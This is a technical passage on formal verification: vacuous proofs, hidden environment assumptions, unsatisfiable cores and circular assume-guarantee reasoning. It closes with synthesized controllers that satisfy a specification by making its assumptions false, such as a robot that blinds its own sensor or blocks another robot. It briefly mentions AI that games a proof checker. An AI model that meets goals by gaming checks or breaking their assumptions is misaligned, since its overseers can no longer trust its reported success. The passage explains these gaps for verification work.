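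Researchers also disagree about the definition. The replacement test depends on a specification's wording, so two specifications with the same meaning can get different results. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, by Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, gives an example that in plain words reads "whenever the system is busy, it eventually grants access, and whenever it is not busy, it eventually grants access". Since a system is always either busy or not busy, this means that it always eventually grants access. The long version is vacuous in every system that satisfies it, because "busy" doesn't affect whether it holds, while the short version isn't vacuous in any of them. An engineer can find this kind of redundancy before the system exists by comparing the specification with simplified versions of itself. *Semantic Vacuity* (2015) proposes a definition under which two specifications with the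 same meaning always get the same result.

Irrelevant details of the model can change the result too. One example is the rule "if the robot is braking, it is still braking in the next step", checked on a robot that brakes all the time. "Is braking" occurs twice with opposite polarity, so neither *true* nor *false* is sure to be the strictest replacement to test. Under the original definition, the rule is then vacuous only if it stays true under every replacement that the model's vocabulary can express. If the model describes only the brakes, nothing in it ever changes, so every replacement leaves the rule true and the rule is vacuous. Adding a blinking light with no connection to the brakes makes the rule non-vacuous, because "if the light is on, it is still on in the next step" is false.

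Gurfinkel and Chechik's solution, bisimulation vacuity, requires the rule to still hold after the replacement in every model that behaves like the original, whatever additional signals the model contains. Adding a blinking light therefore doesn't change the result. For some specifications, the running time of this check can grow exponentially or worse. But Gurfinkel and Chechik show that the check is no harder than ordinary model checking for specifications that say what must happen on every run, as most safety properties do.

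Their definition and the original one agree whenever the subformula occurs only once, so the dispute doesn't affect the robot's braking rule. It matters for more complicated specifications, and researchers have not settled it. Fisman and colleagues concluded from experience that no single definition is best, and in 2015 *Semantic Vacuity* reported that none had yet been generally accepted. If a certificate describes a proof as "non-vacuous", its readers need to know which definition the tool used.

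### What a witness leaves out

The *SystemVerilog Assertions Handbook* notes that in formal verification, a successful cover property shows only that there is at least one way to satisfy it. A witness has the same limitation, so if an over-constraint removes most of the legal runs but leaves a few ordinary ones, the tool will still print one of those.

An engineer can prove that the robot that reacts at 1.5 m is safe by assuming that people approach at no more than about 0.27 m/s. The specification is that the robot never touches a person while it is moving. Replacing "touches a person" with *true* changes the specification to "the robot never moves", which is false. Replacing "it is moving" with *true* changes it to "the robot never touches anyone", which is also false because a person can walk into the robot after it has stopped. Since both replacements make the specification false, the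 proof is not vacuous.

The witness also looks fine. In one possible run, a person walks towards the robot at 0.2 m/s. The robot needs 1.42 m to stop safely, so it stops with 8 cm to spare. A careful engineer might wonder why the person walks so slowly, but the tool could equally print a run in which the person stands still. The robot would then stop 30 cm away, and nothing would look unusual.

The assumption that nobody is in the robot's area gives very different results:

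| Check | Assumption: nobody is in the area | Assumption: people approach at up to 0.27 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "it is moving" with *true* | Still passes, so the proof is vacuous | Fails, so this part matters |
| Ask for a run in which a person comes near the moving robot | No such run | The tool prints one |
| Compare the reachable code with and without the assumption | The code that reacts to people becomes unreachable | No difference |
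| Ask for a person who approaches at 1.5 m/s | No such run | No such run |

The comparison of reachable code would expose the 0.27 m/s limit only if the robot's program had a separate branch for people who approach quickly. This program has a single branch for everyone within 1.5 m, and slow walkers alone make it reachable. NVIDIA's overly broad packet constraint could also go undetected, because the values it excludes may have no separate code.

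Only the last check in the table exposes the speed limit, and an engineer has to think of that check. The *SystemVerilog Assertions Handbook* suggests covering the boundaries of a range when covering every case is impractical. For the robot, this would mean asking the tool for one example with a person who stands still and another with the fastest person in the warehouse. But the engineer must get that top speed from a source other than the proof. If they copy it from the assumption, they will ask for a person who approaches at 0.27 m/s, and the tool will find an example without exposing the limit.

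## Finding which assumptions a proof depends on

A cover property exposes the robot's 0.27 m/s limit only if an engineer thinks to check for a person moving faster than that. Tools can also report which assumptions a proof needs, or how far an assumption can change before the proof fails. The engineer can then compare those assumptions with the real surroundings.

### When the environment does all the work

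Some proofs depend only on the model of the environment, not on the system. In *Finding Environment Guarantees*, Chechik, Gheorghiu and Gurfinkel call a property an environment guarantee if the environment model makes it hold whatever component an engineer puts in it. In their example, a sensor detects cars waiting at a traffic light, and the property is that whenever a car trips the sensor, the light eventually turns green. If a mistake in the environment model leaves the sensor permanently off, the property holds for every controller, including one that never turns the light green.

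A vacuity check would also flag this proof, but it wouldn't show whether the fault lies in the environment or the controller. The robot with jammed brakes also satisfies its braking rule vacuously, but the environment doesn't guarantee that rule, because a robot without brakes would violate it.

The direct way to find environment guarantees is to check the property on the environment combined with every possible component, but there are too many components to check. Even a controller with no memory, ten on/off inputs and one on/off output could follow any of 2¹⁰²⁴ different rules. Chechik and colleagues instead treat the environment as an open system. They delete the rules that describe the component and check the property on the remaining rules, which describe the environment. If the result is "true" or "false", the environment alone determines whether the property holds. If it is "maybe",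 the component probably matters, though the method can miss some guarantees.

For properties that say what must happen on every run, a simpler version of the test finds every case where the property depends on how the component behaves. The engineer lets the component's outputs change arbitrarily at every step. This arbitrary component can do anything a real one could, so a property that holds with it holds with any real component.

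Chechik and colleagues tried the simpler version on an existing model of TCAS II, the equipment that warns airline pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They treated the pilot's own aircraft as the component and a neighbouring aircraft as the environment. Four properties passed on the full model. Three of them still passed after the researchers removed every rule for the pilot's own aircraft:

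- The choice of manoeuvre is never ambiguous.
- The advice never switches directly from climbing faster to descending faster.
- A more complicated property relates the advice to changes in the other aircraft's direction. It passed because its trigger never occurred.

The first two properties should depend on the logic that chooses the manoeuvre, but the model's builder had apparently simplified much of that logic away, so that the other aircraft controlled the advice. The fourth property, about how the system calculates the strength of a manoeuvre, did depend on the component, although a vacuity check flagged it. These faults are in a simplified model, not in the equipment that aircraft carry, but because of them the three proofs gave no information about the equipment's logic. Each of the three checks took about 4 seconds on the environment alone and 20 to 28 seconds on the full model, so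 an engineer can quickly run them before the main proof.

The same test works on the warehouse robot. If the proof assumes that nobody is in the robot's area, it still succeeds for a robot that drives at random. Chechik and colleagues argue that an environment guarantee always points to a problem, either because the environment model is wrong or because the property belongs to the environment. If the robot is behind a locked fence, the second explanation applies, and the engineer should be verifying the gate's lock. If the proof instead assumes that people approach at up to 0.27 m/s, the random robot will hit one of them. The environment alone doesn't guarantee safety here, so the test doesn't flag the assumed speed limit.

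### Which facts the proof used

Many tools prove a property by contradiction. They combine the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, the system S and the negation of the property P, and show that nothing can satisfy

A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ ∧ S ∧ ¬P.

Often a subset of these parts is enough for a contradiction. Computer scientists call such a subset an unsatisfiable core, and many solvers can print one. An engineer could delete everything outside the core and the property would still hold.

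Suppose the proof for the robot that reacts at 1.5 m has forty assumptions, many of them about the battery, the shelves and the lighting. The core would contain little more than the robot's speed, reaction time, braking power and reaction distance, and the 0.27 m/s limit on people's speed. The core doesn't show that the limit is wrong, but a reviewer is more likely to question it in a list of five assumptions than one of forty.

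The parts missing from a core can also be informative. If ¬P is missing, the assumptions and the system contradict each other, so any property would pass. If S is missing, the property is an environment guarantee. If the core consists only of ¬P, the property is true of every system, so proving it shows nothing about this one.

Shlyakhter, Seater and colleagues, in *Debugging Overconstrained Declarative Models Using Unsatisfiable Cores*, built this into the tool for Alloy, a language in which engineers describe a system by listing constraints on its behaviour. They give the example of a web cache, which stores copies of pages from other servers and must never return an out-of-date one. The property passed, but the core left out the whole line that describes how the cache updates itself. This happened because the model treated the cache as a server and had a rule that all servers return fresh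 pages, so it assumed what the property was supposed to show. One of the researchers had made this mistake while simplifying a larger model.

They then ran the tool on models they believed were sound and found serious flaws in two. One model declared seven types of operation but limited the tool to at most six. No run could satisfy both, and the core pointed directly to the declaration of the seven types.

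A large core is weak evidence that the assumptions are sound, because subtler over-constraints can leave most of the model in the core. A model of Iolus, a scheme for sending encrypted messages to groups, wrongly shared certain keys with an entire group instead of one subgroup. This excluded many legal runs but left enough that the proof still needed most of the model, so the core did not reveal the mistake. It showed up only when the researchers limited the check to runs with at least three key servers, and the core then left out both the property and the rules for how the system changes. In a model of Firewire, a standard for connecting devices, a mistake ruled out all but the shortest runs for most network layouts, and the core did little to help find it.

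Dafny, a programming language whose tools prove that code meets its specification, uses cores to print two kinds of warning. The first flags contradictory assumptions. In one example, a programmer hasn't yet written a search function and assumes that it returns a position strictly between *start* and *end*. Another part of the program calls the function with *start* as 0 and *end* as 1. No whole number lies between 0 and 1, so the tool can prove any claim after that call, including false ones.

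The second warning is for assumptions that no proof used. A binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range, so a programmer would assume that the list is sorted. In Dafny's example, the tool reports that this assumption is unnecessary, because the specification requires only that the program never reads outside the list, which holds even if the list is unsorted. The unused assumption is harmless, but it shows that the specification doesn't require the search to find the right item.

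These warnings add about 30% to verification time, and the tool can miss cases because a solver's core may include parts that the proof doesn't need. A cruder test for contradictions is to add a claim that is always false, as *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) does when checking proofs about Dafny programs. If the tool proves the claim, the assumptions contradict each other, but failing to prove it doesn't show that they are consistent, because the solver can overlook a contradiction.

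Removing unneeded parts from a core takes further work. Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016), in *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*, describe a simple method that removes one part of the model, tries the proof again, and puts the part back only if the proof fails. Once every part has been tried, the remaining set is minimal, meaning that no other part can be removed. This can take a long time because every attempt is a new proof, so they also give a faster method that starts from the solver's own cores and gets close to a minimal one. Even a minimal set of solver statements may not be a minimal set of assumptions, since one assumption can become many statements. *Designers Work Less with Quality Formal Equivalence Checking* therefore directly minimises the assumptions in proofs that two versions of a circuit are equivalent, which leaves designers fewer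 to handle by hand.

A proof can have several minimal cores. Suppose the robot reacts at 2.85 m, and its proof assumes both that a fence keeps everyone out and that people approach at no more than 1.5 m/s. Either assumption is enough, so one minimal core contains the fence and another contains the speed limit. If a tool prints only the core with the fence, a reader might conclude that an open gate makes the robot dangerous, even though the robot would still stop in time for anyone walking at up to 1.5 m/s.

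### Searching for the constraint that blocks a run

When a tool reports that a cover property is unreachable, the engineer may have hundreds of constraints to check. Siemens' *Formal Tech Tip* (2015) recommends a divide-and-conquer method by Anshul Jain of the verification company Oski Technology. The engineer first removes all the constraints to see whether the property is still unreachable. If it is now reachable, the engineer puts back half of the constraints and runs the tool again. If the property becomes unreachable again, the constraint responsible is in that half; otherwise it is in the other. The engineer keeps splitting the half that contains it until one constraint is left. Ten halvings reduce 1,000 constraints to one, and Siemens gives 15 runs as the worst case.

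These figures apply when a single constraint is at fault. If the problem is a pair of constraints, such as "at most 1 m/s" and "at least 2 m/s", and each half contains one of them, both halves pass when tested separately. The engineer can find the pair by keeping the second half switched on while searching the first, then keeping the constraint found there switched on while searching the second. With 1,000 constraints, this takes about 20 runs.

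Verification Academy's *Minimizing Constraints to Debug Vacuous Proofs*, Jain's account of the method, argues that most design bugs that model checking misses in industry can be reduced to a failing cover property. For example, once an engineer writes a cover property for a person approaching at 1.5 m/s, the search will quickly find the 0.27 m/s limit.

### Changing the assumptions to see what breaks

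An engineer can also test an assumption that nobody suspects by dropping or weakening it and running the proof again. If the proof still passes, it didn't need the assumption. If it fails, the tool prints a counterexample, and someone who knows the warehouse can judge whether it could happen there. Chatterjee and colleagues' program does something similar with random tests of chips, though a failed test is less informative than a counterexample.

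For a numerical assumption, the engineer can search for the value at which the proof breaks. For the robot that reacts at 1.5 m, one such assumption is w, the fastest speed at which people may approach. The proof passes at w = 0 and fails at w = 1.5 m/s, so the engineer tries 0.75 and then 0.375, which both fail, and then 0.19, which passes. After seven runs, the engineer has narrowed the limit to between 0.27 and 0.28 m/s without using the formula for the reaction distance.

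*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) generalises this idea by defining a system's robustness as the largest set of deviations from the assumed environment under which the property still holds. Two designs can both satisfy the property under normal conditions but differ in robustness. If people approach at no more than 0.2 m/s, both the robot that reacts at 1.5 m and the one that reacts at 2.85 m are safe, but the second remains safe at speeds up to 1.5 m/s.

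The definition covers sets of deviations because changing one assumption at a time can be misleading. Suppose the robot reacts at 2.85 m, and its proof assumes that people approach at up to 1.2 m/s and that the brakes slow it by 2 m/s². There seems to be room for error in both numbers:

| Fastest approach | Braking | Reaction distance needed | Is 2.85 m enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m/s | 2.0 m/s² | 2.52 m | Yes |
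| 1.4 m/s | 2.0 m/s² | 2.74 m | Yes |
| 1.2 m/s | 1.8 m/s² | 2.76 m | Yes |
| 1.4 m/s | 1.8 m/s² | 3.01 m | No |

The robot can cope with slightly faster people or slightly weaker brakes, but not with both. Dropping one assumption at a time has a similar weakness. If two files contain the 0.27 m/s limit, removing it from only one of them doesn't affect the proof, so the limit looks unnecessary.

### Injecting faults into the system

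An engineer can also damage the system on purpose, rather than change the assumptions, and see whether any proof fails. If every proof still passes, either the specification doesn't cover the damaged part, the assumptions exclude the cases where it matters, or the damage didn't change the system's behaviour. An environment guarantee is the extreme case, in which the property holds however the system is damaged.

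Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, changed the code of 794 verified Dafny programs and checked whether the proofs still passed. One program returns the elements that two lists have in common. If someone deletes the lines that add elements to the result, the program always returns an empty list, but the proof still passes. This is because the specification requires everything in the result to be in both lists, but doesn't require the result to include every shared element.

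Their tool made 118,458 small changes of this kind. On average, a program's specifications caught 82% of the changes that gave a clear result. Of all the changes, 30,459 survived. Amaral and colleagues examined 284 of these, from 24 files, which took one person eight hours. They found that 77 revealed weaknesses in five specifications and 50 were unclear. The other 157, more than half, were false alarms because they hadn't changed what the program does. A surviving change therefore suggests that a specification may be weak but doesn't prove it.

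Silva and colleagues remove the false alarms by having their tool look for a changed program that still passes the proof, together with an input on which it gives a different result from the original. One program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too big, but its specification requires only that the answer isn't negative. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also satisfies the specification.

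Of the 3,910 verified methods in two collections of benchmark programs, 3,323 (85%) had specifications that allowed more than one result for some input. Programmers sometimes want to allow several answers, so these specifications are not necessarily mistakes. For example, a function that finds an item in a list may be free to return either position if the item appears twice. But one of the collections automatically labels its specifications as strong or weak, and among its files with a single method, 70% of the specifications labelled strong turned out to be weak.

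Fault injection is better at finding gaps in a specification than at finding false assumptions about the environment. For the robot with the 0.27 m/s limit, removing the brakes or shortening the reaction distance to 1.4 m makes the proof fail, so the proof looks sensitive to everything that matters. If a fault made the robot ignore anyone moving faster than 1 m/s, the proof would still succeed, which would reveal that it depends on the limit. But tools usually create faults by making small changes to existing code, and this robot's code doesn't measure how fast people move, so they are unlikely to create that fault.

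### A branch predictor that passed too early

Parmar and colleagues at Synopsys used several of these checks together on a real chip design, a branch predictor. The original team had written 141 assertions, 19 cover properties and 40 constraints. More than 80% of the properties had only bounded proofs. The team and the designers judged 15 clock cycles deep enough, reviewed the results and declared the work complete.

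Parmar and colleagues used cover properties to measure how many cycles the design needs to reach its various states, and found that 15 cycles were too few. When they searched further, 33 of the 141 assertions failed between cycles 16 and 20. They found four bugs, all of which caused wrong branch predictions and would have been serious in a finished chip.

They also measured how much of the design the assertions tested. About 13% of it had no connection to any assertion. But a connection doesn't mean a proof uses that part, so they identified the logic the proofs relied on, much as an unsatisfiable core does. Even then, an assertion may test only one aspect of that logic. They give the example of a counter whose only assertion is that it stays the same when nothing enters or leaves a queue. If a fault made the counter go down instead of up when something enters, the assertion would still pass.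 To find such gaps, they injected 2,150 faults into the branch predictor, and the assertions missed about 30% of them. Eight new assertions and three new constraints closed the gaps.

The paper contradicts itself on over-constraints. Its description of the method reports that the analysis found several over-constraints and that removing them exposed bugs. Its results section reports that constraints blocked none of the 1,110 cover points, and attributes all four bugs to insufficient depth. The case is good evidence that a bounded proof can stop too early, but not that over-constraints hid bugs.

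### Comparing assumptions with data

All the methods so far analyse the model, but an engineer can also compare its assumptions with outside data. An environment assumption states precisely what the environment does, so a program can check it against simulations or recordings. For example, a warehouse camera that measures how fast people approach the robot would record a violation of the 0.27 m/s limit as soon as someone walked towards it at a normal pace.

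A simulation is a weaker test than a recording, because its author also has to decide how fast the simulated people walk. Recordings can disprove an assumption but can't prove it. Suppose the engineer raises the limit to 1.5 m/s, and the camera records 1,000 approaches without a violation. If these approaches are independent and typical of the warehouse, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of approaches exceed the limit. With 200 approaches a day, someone could still exceed it about every two days.

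## Assumptions passed from one component to another

When an assumption is about another component rather than the people in a warehouse, the engineers who built that component may be able to prove it. Verifying large systems depends on such proofs because tools usually can't check the whole system at once. Two components with 1,000 states each can have a million states together, and three can have a billion. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) describe this growth in the number of states as the usual obstacle to checking a concurrent system directly, and present verifying the system in parts as a way to reduce it.

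An engineer who verifies one part has to assume something about its neighbours. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the engineer proves statements of the form

⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩.

*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) defines this to mean that any system that contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies the property P. Someone then has to show that the components around M make A true.

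Suppose the warehouse robot gets its distance measurements from a ceiling camera built by another team. For people who approach at up to 1.5 m/s, the robot must react by the time they are 2.85 m away. Its designers make it react when the camera reports 3 m, and their proof assumes that the camera is never wrong by more than 0.15 m. The camera team proves that the error stays below 0.1 m while the lights are on, which satisfies the robot team's assumption. The combined proof still assumes that the lights are on and that nobody approaches faster than 1.5 m/s, because no component guarantees either. If the camera team had proved only that the error stays below 0.2 m, both proofs would be correct but the robot could still hit someone.

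*Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981) introduced this kind of proof for programs that run in parallel and exchange messages. Earlier methods needed a separate argument that the programs didn't interfere with one another, and that argument depended on the programs' inner workings. Chandy and Misra explain in *Final Scientific Report for AFOSR grant AFOSR 81-0205* (1985) that replacing one program without disturbing the rest requires the ability to prove properties of each program in isolation.

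### The Skynet counterexample

Dan Gisselquist, the engineer behind ZipCPU, used to recommend a shortcut for combining proofs about chips. A designer first verifies a small module alone, with assumptions about its inputs and assertions about its outputs. The designer then verifies the parent, the larger module that contains it, with the two swapped, so that the tool must prove the small module's assumptions and can assume its assertions. This seems reasonable, because the tool has already proved that the assertions follow from the assumptions.

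In December 2018 Gisselquist withdrew the advice. C. Wolf, the developer of SBY, had supplied a counterexample named after Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films. The Skynet module has a 32-bit input and one output, which in the example kills all humans if it ever turns on. The module turns the output on when the input is 0xdeadbeef, one of about 4.3 billion possible values. The parent module, Cyberdyne, has no logic of its own and passes its input to Skynet.

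| Statement | Skynet alone | Cyberdyne with the swap | Cyberdyne with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is on exactly when the input is 0xdeadbeef | Circuit | Circuit | Circuit |
| The input is never 0xdeadbeef | Assumed | To prove | To prove |
| The output is never on | To prove | Assumed | To prove |
| Result | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Nothing in Cyberdyne blocks 0xdeadbeef, so its proof should fail. With the swap, it passes for the following reason:

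1. The solver assumes that the output is never on.
2. Skynet's circuit is still part of the design, and it turns the output on whenever 0xdeadbeef arrives.
3. A run in which 0xdeadbeef arrives would therefore break the assumption, so the solver discards it.
4. In all the runs that remain, the input is never 0xdeadbeef, and the assertion passes.

The proof about Skynet shows that if the input is not 0xdeadbeef, the output is off. The proof about Cyberdyne shows that if the output is off, the input is not 0xdeadbeef. Both implications are also true when the input is 0xdeadbeef and the output is on, and in that case everyone dies.

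A cover property might not have helped. If an engineer had used one to look for a run in which 0xdeadbeef reaches Skynet, the tool would have reported that none exists. The proof about Cyberdyne was supposed to establish the same thing, so the result would have seemed to confirm it.

Gisselquist's repair still turns the module's assumptions into assertions, but keeps its assertions as assertions. The proof about Cyberdyne then fails, as it should. But the tool must prove everything about the module again inside the parent, so the work grows with each level of the design, which is what engineers split designs up to avoid.

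He also considered simpler repairs. One removes the module's circuit and keeps only its properties, which cuts the link between output and input. But the solver can then choose any output the properties allow, so the parent's proof can use only what someone has written down about the module. Another keeps the circuit but drops the module's own assertions, which makes proofs by induction harder. In these proofs, the tool assumes that the assertions have held for several clock cycles and shows that they hold in the next. Without the module's assertions, the tool may start from register values that never occur in practice.

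Gisselquist had used the shortcut in many designs. He hadn't kept count, but he thought it caused problems in perhaps "thirty percent or more" of the proofs, depending on the design. One proof he was working on that morning had passed until he applied a repair. This is one engineer's recollection of his own work, and he doesn't say how many of the affected designs contained real bugs, but it suggests that the mistake can occur in ordinary designs as well as in an invented one.

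### When a circular argument is sound

The two Skynet proofs are circular, since each assumes what the other proves, but some circular arguments are valid. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives an example with two variables, c and d, that both start at 0. One process repeatedly copies d into c, and another repeatedly copies c into d. The first process guarantees that c is always 0 if d is always 0, and the second guarantees that d is always 0 if c is always 0. It is correct to conclude that both variables are always 0.

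The variables c and d both start at 0, and each variable's process can only copy the other variable. If both have been 0 up to some step, that step can only copy a 0, so both are still 0 afterwards. They therefore always stay 0.

The same argument fails if "is always 0" is replaced with "eventually equals 1". The first process guarantees that c eventually equals 1 if d does, and the second guarantees the reverse. Both guarantees are true, but neither variable ever equals 1, because the processes copy zeros forever.

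Two robots can deadlock at a narrow door if each waits for the other to go first. Neither ever goes through, so each satisfies the specification "if the other robot eventually goes through, so do I". The chip deadlock that Agarwal and colleagues reported went unnoticed in the same way.

The difference is whether a property can fail at a definite moment. If "c is always 0" is false, there is a first step at which c is not 0, and the step-by-step argument rules that step out. "The robot eventually goes through the door" never fails at a particular moment, because the robot could always go later. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission". Computer scientists call a property that can fail only at a definite moment a safety property, and one that requires something good to happen eventually a liveness property.

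The earlier paper *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) proved a general theorem about when components with mutual assumptions can be combined. Its main condition is that the assumptions are safety properties. The guarantees may include liveness, which matters because a system that does nothing satisfies any safety property. For example, a robot that never leaves its charger satisfies the requirement that it never hit anyone while moving.

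The order in which assumptions and guarantees fail also matters. Suppose a component's specification is "if the assumption E holds, then the guarantee M holds". The component can break M on Monday and still satisfy this specification if its environment breaks E on Tuesday, because E is then false for the run as a whole. The 1995 paper therefore uses a stronger specification, which Abadi and Lamport summarise as requiring M to stay true at least one step longer than E.

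In plain terms, components may rely on one another in a circle under three conditions:

- Each assumption can fail only at a definite moment.
- Each component keeps its guarantee for at least one step longer than its assumption holds.
- The components' guarantees, together with any assumption about the outside world, imply every component's assumption.

Skynet breaks the second condition. Its output turns on in the same clock cycle that 0xdeadbeef arrives, so its guarantee and its assumption fail at the same time. Cyberdyne breaks the third condition because it guarantees nothing about the input.

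The extra step was already part of Misra and Chandy's method. *A Proof Technique for Rely/Guarantee Properties* (Stark, 1986) restates their definition using traces, which are lists of the messages a process has exchanged so far. The guarantee must hold before the process exchanges any messages. After that, if the assumption held for every shorter beginning of a trace, the guarantee must hold for the whole trace. For example, if the assumption holds through the fourth message, the guarantee must hold through the fifth. *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (Misra, Chandy and Smith, 1982) proves safety by induction on the number of messages and uses a different technique for liveness.

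Stark's own rule covers liveness too, but the engineer must separately prove that, in every run, at least one of the conditions in each circle of dependence holds. For the robots at the door, the designers could add a rule that the robot with the lower serial number goes first. That robot no longer waits for the other, so the engineer can prove that it goes through, and then that the other follows. According to *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015), McMillan later introduced a rule for circular arguments about liveness.

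Circular rules seem to be more convenient than non-circular ones, but not more powerful. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) presents circular rules whose proofs a program can efficiently convert to and from non-circular proofs. It also shows that several earlier circular rules, though sound, can't prove every true property of a combined system, so failing to find a proof with one of them doesn't mean the system is faulty.

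### Certifying the connections

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, extend this kind of reasoning to a wider range of systems, including some that change continuously. They start from a Moore machine, a component whose output depends only on its internal state. In state s, it produces the output v(s), and an input i takes it to the state u(s, i). To certify it, an engineer chooses a condition φ for safe states, an assumption α about inputs and a guarantee γ about outputs, and then proves

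φ(s) ∧ α(i) ⇒ φ(u(s, i)) and φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s)).

The first formula means that an acceptable input takes a safe state to another safe state. The second means that safe states produce acceptable outputs. Because the output depends only on the state, a bad input can't affect the output until the next step, so the guarantee holds for one step longer than the assumption.

To certify a system, the theorem requires a certificate for each component and another for the wiring that connects them. The wiring certificate must show that the components' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, imply every component's assumption. It must also show that the components' guarantees imply the guarantee for the whole system. Misra and Chandy's 1981 theorem, as Stark restates it, has the same two requirements.

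The wiring certificate would expose the fault in Cyberdyne. Skynet isn't a Moore machine, because its output depends directly on its current input, but a designer could make it one by adding a register that delays the output by one cycle, and then certify it under the assumption that 0xdeadbeef never arrives. To certify Cyberdyne's wiring, the designer would have to show that if the output is off now, the current input isn't 0xdeadbeef. This is false, because the current output depends on the previous input. The wiring passes only if Cyberdyne is also certified under the assumption that 0xdeadbeef never arrives, and whoever builds the system around Cyberdyne must then prove that this assumption holds.

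When an assumption is about the world outside the system, no component can guarantee that it holds. Abadi and Lamport gave the example of a keyboard in 1993. Its designers can assume that the user never presses two keys at once, but the system can't control the user's fingers. For this reason, Abadi and Lamport insist that an assumption is not a constraint on the environment, although chip engineers call it a "constraint".

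For continuous motion there is no "next step" on which to base a circular argument, so Capucci and Myers use a numerical margin instead. They work with Lyapunov functions, which measure how far a system is from rest. Such a function φ is zero when the system is at rest and positive otherwise. For a system in state x with an outside disturbance a, the certificate requires that

rate of change of φ ≤ α(a) − κ(φ(x)),

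where α limits the effect of the disturbance and κ describes how strongly the system returns to rest. Both are zero at zero, and κ grows without limit as φ does. If the disturbance stops, φ falls towards zero.

Suppose two robot arms are bolted to the same table. Let x and y measure how much each arm is shaking, and suppose that

x′ = −x + k·y and y′ = −y + k·x,

where x′ and y′ are the rates at which the shaking changes and k is the share that passes through the table. For any k, each arm settles down if the other does. But that doesn't settle whether the pair does. If x and y are both 1 and k is 0.5, each rate is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the shaking dies away. If k is 2, each rate is −1 + 2 = 1, and the arms shake each other harder and harder.

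Capucci and Myers deal with this by giving each connection a "slack", which measures how much the connection reduces the components' tendency to return to rest. Slacks add up as an engineer joins more parts, and some of that tendency must remain. For the two arms, this means k must be less than 1. Knowing that each arm is stable isn't enough to tell whether the pair is, so the engineer also has to find out how strongly the table connects them.

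The theorem covers only the safety of a system's state and this form of stability. Capucci and Myers plan to extend it to more general properties over time and leave practical tools to future work. An AI developer who assembled a world model from separately certified parts would also have to certify the connections between them.

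## Systems that meet a specification by breaking its assumptions

Many systems can affect the conditions that their proofs assume. A robot, for example, controls where its sensor points. This is a particular problem in synthesis, where an engineer writes down assumptions A and guarantees G, and a program builds a controller for which "if A, then G" is true on every run. The conditional is also true whenever A is false, so a controller can satisfy it by making A false.

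Suppose the warehouse robot has a single sensor, and the engineer assumes that it reports every person within 0.1 s of their coming within 2.85 m. The guarantee is still that the robot never touches anyone while it is moving, and the specification requires this only if the assumption holds. One controller brakes when the sensor reports a person. Another slides the robot along the walls with its sensor pressed against them. If nobody comes within 2.85 m, the robot with the second controller touches nobody. If somebody does, the sensor misses them, so the assumption is false and the specification is met even if the robot runs into them. Both controllers therefore meet the specification, which does not rank the first above the second.

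A system can meet a specification by breaking its assumptions even when the model is completely accurate, including about walls blocking sensors, and the proof is sound. This distinguishes the problem from policies that exploit errors in a world model and from AI that games a proof checker. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares the problem to a coach who promises to win a match as long as none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep that promise by injuring one of them shortly before the end.

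### The GR(1) format

Synthesis from an arbitrary temporal-logic specification can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the specification's length. Engineers therefore often use a restricted format called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". Its assumptions and guarantees can describe how a run starts, what holds at every step, and what happens again and again forever. If a₁ to aₘ are the recurring events that the engineer assumes, and g₁ to gₙ are the ones that the system must bring about, the recurring part of the specification is

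(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ),

where GF means "infinitely often". The tool treats synthesis as a game in which the environment chooses the inputs at each step and the system chooses the outputs. If the system has a strategy that satisfies the specification against every possible environment, the tool turns that strategy into a controller.

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) tests this on a maze with two rows of three cells. Walls separate the rows at both ends, so a robot can change rows only in the middle. The robot must visit the upper left and lower right cells again and again. A second robot could block the middle forever, so the specification assumes that the second robot keeps visiting the lower left and upper right cells. The first robot can reach its goals by waiting for the other to pass.

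The synthesis tool slugs found a different solution. The first robot waits until the second has moved to the upper row, then drives to the lower left cell and stays there. The second robot can never visit that cell again, so the assumption is false, and the first robot has met its specification without visiting the upper left. If the second robot doesn't move at the start, the first parks in the middle passage instead. According to Majumdar and colleagues, tools such as slugs regularly produce controllers like this.

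A stricter reading of GR(1), which Bloem and colleagues attribute to Klein and Pnueli among others, closes part of the gap. It requires the system to keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions, much as Abadi and Lamport require a guarantee to outlast its assumption. Suppose a controller must grant each request in the next step, and the engineer assumes that requests keep coming forever and that nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. A controller that never grants anything satisfies the plain conditional, because nobody may ask again after the first unanswered request, so the requests stop and the first assumption fails.

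The stricter reading rules this controller out, since the missing grant breaks a safety guarantee while the environment is still following its rules. But if the guarantee requires only that a grant eventually follow each request, it is a liveness property, and a controller that grants nothing is correct again. The maze robot's goals are also liveness properties.

The stricter reading doesn't rule out the robot that covers its sensor either. If someone walks towards it at 1.5 m/s while it drives towards them at 2 m/s, they collide about 0.8 s after the person comes within 2.85 m. The sensor assumption fails after 0.1 s, so the guarantee no longer applies when they collide.

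### Testing whether a specification has the gap

Maoz and Ringert (2016) devised a test for this problem. A specification is well-separated if the system has no way to force the environment to break its assumptions. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, added the test to slugs. It works as follows:

1. Keep all the assumptions about the environment.
2. Remove the rules about how the system starts and what it may do, so that it can do anything.
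3. Replace its recurring goals with *false*, which no system can achieve.
4. Check whether the system can still win from some state that the environment can reach within its rules.

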